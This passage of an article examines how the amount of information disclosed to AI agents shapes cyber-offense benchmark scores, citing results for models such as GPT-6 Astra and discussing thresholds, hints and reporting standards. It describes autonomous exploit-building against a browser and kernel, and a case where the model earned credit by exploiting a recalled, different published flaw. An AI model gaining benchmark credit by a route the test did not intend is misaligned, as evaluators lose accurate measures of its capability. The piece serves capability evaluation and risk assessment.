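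The table lists recent scores and the information disclosed to the agent for each. Some of Astra's figures come from noze's article *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives numbers for results that OpenAI's card shows as charts. The web results come from ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that the agents had no source code.

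| Test | What the agent receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's web penetration test | The running application, without source code | Astra found 32% of the known flaws, GPT-6 Cyber 40.3% |
| FrontierCyber | A security objective, without a location or method | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges |
| Sandbox Bench | Source code of the target and its dependencies | Astra solved 10 of 22 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Source code, relevant file paths, and broad categories of flaw and error | Astra 85.4% |
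| ExploitBench | Source code, description, patch, and vulnerable and repaired builds | Astra 100% |
| ExploitGym | Source code, description and proof of concept | Astra 42.4%, GPT-6 Cyber 48.5% |

Scores don't rise with the amount of information given between SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym, because the two benchmarks have different goals. SEC-bench Pro only requires the agent to trigger the flaw, while ExploitGym requires a full exploit. Comparing two benchmarks therefore can't replace running one benchmark at two disclosure levels.

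OpenAI's most direct evidence about autonomous attacks comes from two tests without hints. In each test, Astra received a goal, standard research tools, and the source code and builds of a widely used browser or operating-system kernel. It could search the web and use up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to contribute ideas. In the browser test, Astra built a working exploit chain after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

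FrontierCyber, a set of tests on real software and hardware, also gives the agent little information. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that the company doesn't tell the agent where to look or how to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the hardest category. According to OpenAI's card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with the browser and kernel results, but the targets, tools and time may all have differed. For example, Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet.

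Anthropic also combines different kinds of test. In its September 2026 summary of results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Firefox 147 and a test based on OSS-Fuzz, but doesn't state what information the agents received. The standard forms of ExploitBench and ExploitGym disclose a specific flaw. SecurityWeek describes the OSS-Fuzz test as measuring how well a model finds flaws and then exploits them with minimal human steering. Claude Opus 5 found flaws at nearly the same rate as Claude Mythos 5 but was well behind at exploiting them. CyberGym isn't among the four tests that Anthropic names or the four public benchmarks that OpenAI adopted for Astra.

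The UK AI Security Institute's results for The Last Ones, its simulated company network, apply to an attacker who is already inside. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that Sol can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access and is told to do so. This conclusion is suitably narrow, because the test provides little evidence of whether Sol could get into the network.

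The institute's scores on separate hacking challenges are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on the institute's expert-level tasks, with a margin of 11.6 points, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 71.4%. The tasks or budgets may have changed between the two tests, but the scores alone don't show which.

### The case for hints and the case against them

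The main argument for giving hints is caution, because a low score without them may hide a capability that better tools or a skilled partner would bring out. Scores with hints can also give early warning. In OpenAI's cyber range, no more than four months passed between the first reported success on Online Retailer with hints and one without them. That is little time to prepare safeguards, though one scenario isn't enough to establish a typical delay.

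The argument against relying on hints is based on how developers define their thresholds, the levels of capability at which they require stronger safeguards. A model meets OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. An agent that starts with a bug description and a patch hasn't shown that it can do either.

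Hints can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If they contain most of the solution, as the full guide did in Wan's experiment, the agent may succeed at a task it could never complete alone. A developer that mistook this for autonomous ability might keep a useful model from defenders. Conde and colleagues argue more generally that tests with a predefined goal don't adequately reward exploration, planning and deciding what to pursue, which matter most in realistic testing. They prefer to count the valid flaws an agent finds in a complex target.

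The right disclosure level depends on the conclusion the assessment is meant to support. Evaluators should give hints when they want to rule out a capability, because failure without hints could have many causes. They should withhold hints when they want to show that a model can attack autonomously.

OpenAI's decisions about its last two main models roughly follow this rule. In July, the company concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical after long research campaigns that were "supervised and redirected over time". It doesn't say whether people or software redirected them, but Sol failed to produce a full exploit even with this help. For Astra, which OpenAI classified as Critical, the experts were not allowed to give the model their own ideas.

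The decision about Sol also shows that a threshold based on autonomy can miss what a model could do with an expert's help. OpenAI found that Sol's main weakness was judgement, including deciding which leads deserved more work. An experienced security researcher could supply some of that judgement, so the two together might have managed attacks that Sol couldn't complete even with some redirection.

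To decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, a sensible assessment would test the model under the conditions the threshold describes. Before ruling the capability out, it would add a level with realistic hints, meaning ones that a skilled partner could give without knowing the answer, such as which component to examine or which type of flaw to try. As agents improve, the level with less information will also remain informative for longer, as BountyBench argued.

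### Is code plus a bug description the most realistic setting?

The November 2026 study *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* makes this claim about CyberGym by comparing the agent to a developer with a bug report. The comparison doesn't fit well because CyberGym's descriptions come from patch notes, so they contain a diagnosis that nobody had when the bug was first reported. The developers would also normally have received OSS-Fuzz's crash trace and triggering input, so they had more evidence of the crash than the agent but less explanation of its cause.

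The study's agents also lacked ordinary development tools, such as a compiler or Python interpreter, and on nine of the ten tasks they could test an input only by submitting it to a server. A developer could build the program and examine it while it ran. The researchers restricted the tools so that the number of submissions would reflect each agent's strategy, but this makes the setting less like a developer's work.

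The setting doesn't closely match an attacker's situation either. In open-source projects, at least, the note attached to a patch usually becomes public along with the patch, so an attacker who can read the note can usually read the patch too. The level that includes the patch would be more realistic.

The study's results show how much the description reveals. The researchers tested 12 configurations of small open models on ten tasks, with three runs per task. Each configuration succeeded in 12 to 21 of its 30 runs. In almost every run the researchers examined, including failed ones, the agent named the vulnerable function and correctly explained the flaw. Success depended on whether the agent could turn that explanation into a working input.

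Giving an agent the code and a description of the flaw is a good way to test whether it can reproduce a flaw from a clear written report. Some developers and attackers start with this information, for example when a researcher sends a report without a test file. But the description leaves the agent little to discover, so a risk assessment about unknown flaws should also include a run with the code alone.

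### What a report needs to state

Readers can interpret a cyber score only if they know how the evaluators produced it. A report should state:

- The exact prompt, including the text that stays the same at every level. The November study used CyberGym's own prompt without changes. OpenAI describes the materials its agents receive in cyber tests but doesn't print the prompts.
- The scoring rules that the agent can read. These can act as hints, as they did in AgentCyberRange.
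- The budget, including time, tokens and helper agents. OpenAI limited ExploitGym runs to two or six hours in July 2026, but in September it removed the time limit and capped tokens instead. Scores from the two cards therefore aren't directly comparable.
- The number of attempts and how the evaluators combined them. Conde and colleagues recommend giving the mean and standard deviation across runs, as well as the distinct flaws found in all runs together. They also recommend reporting time and cost.
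- Refusals, and the safeguards in place during the test. On RemoteExploitBench, which uses business software such as GitLab and Jenkins, ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks while Astra refused them all. A score of zero for Astra would say nothing about its skill.
- The version of the tasks and the verifier. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (10%) in OpenAI's July card and 34 of 226 (15%) in the September one.
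- Results at two or more disclosure levels, with the same tools, budget and scoring. OpenAI gives no such comparison for Astra's cyber tests.

### How a perfect score can mislead

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The agent received the description and patch for each flaw, which put it in the position of an attacker studying a patch. The target was the engine alone, without all the protections of a complete browser. Without these details, a reader might wrongly conclude from the score that Astra can find a way into Chrome whenever it tries.

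The number of attempts also affects the score. Astra had five attempts at each flaw and received full credit if any of them let it run code of its choice. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of attempts on every flaw, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Its chance of doing this on all 41 flaws, and so getting a perfect score, is about 0.99⁴¹, or 66%.

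Astra also earned some of its credit from memory. In one task, it couldn't build a working exploit from the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI acknowledges that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result.

To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The set contains 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. By noze's figures, Astra scored 39.0% on this set, down from 100% on the original, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, down from 78.5%. Memory probably explains only part of the fall. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI describes the new results as rates of running arbitrary code, which suggests that partial progress no longer counts.

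The headline score also doesn't show which form of access was tested. OpenAI notes that its published results for Astra are for Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved security work, not the default version. An ordinary user might therefore get much less help from the model.

Even the newer set doesn't show whether Astra could have found the flaws by itself. OpenAI could test this by rerunning the same 20 tasks without the descriptions, patches, repaired builds or change history that leads to the fix. It would need to count any working exploit, not just those that use the original flaw, since Astra used two previously unknown vulnerabilities in its attacks on this set.
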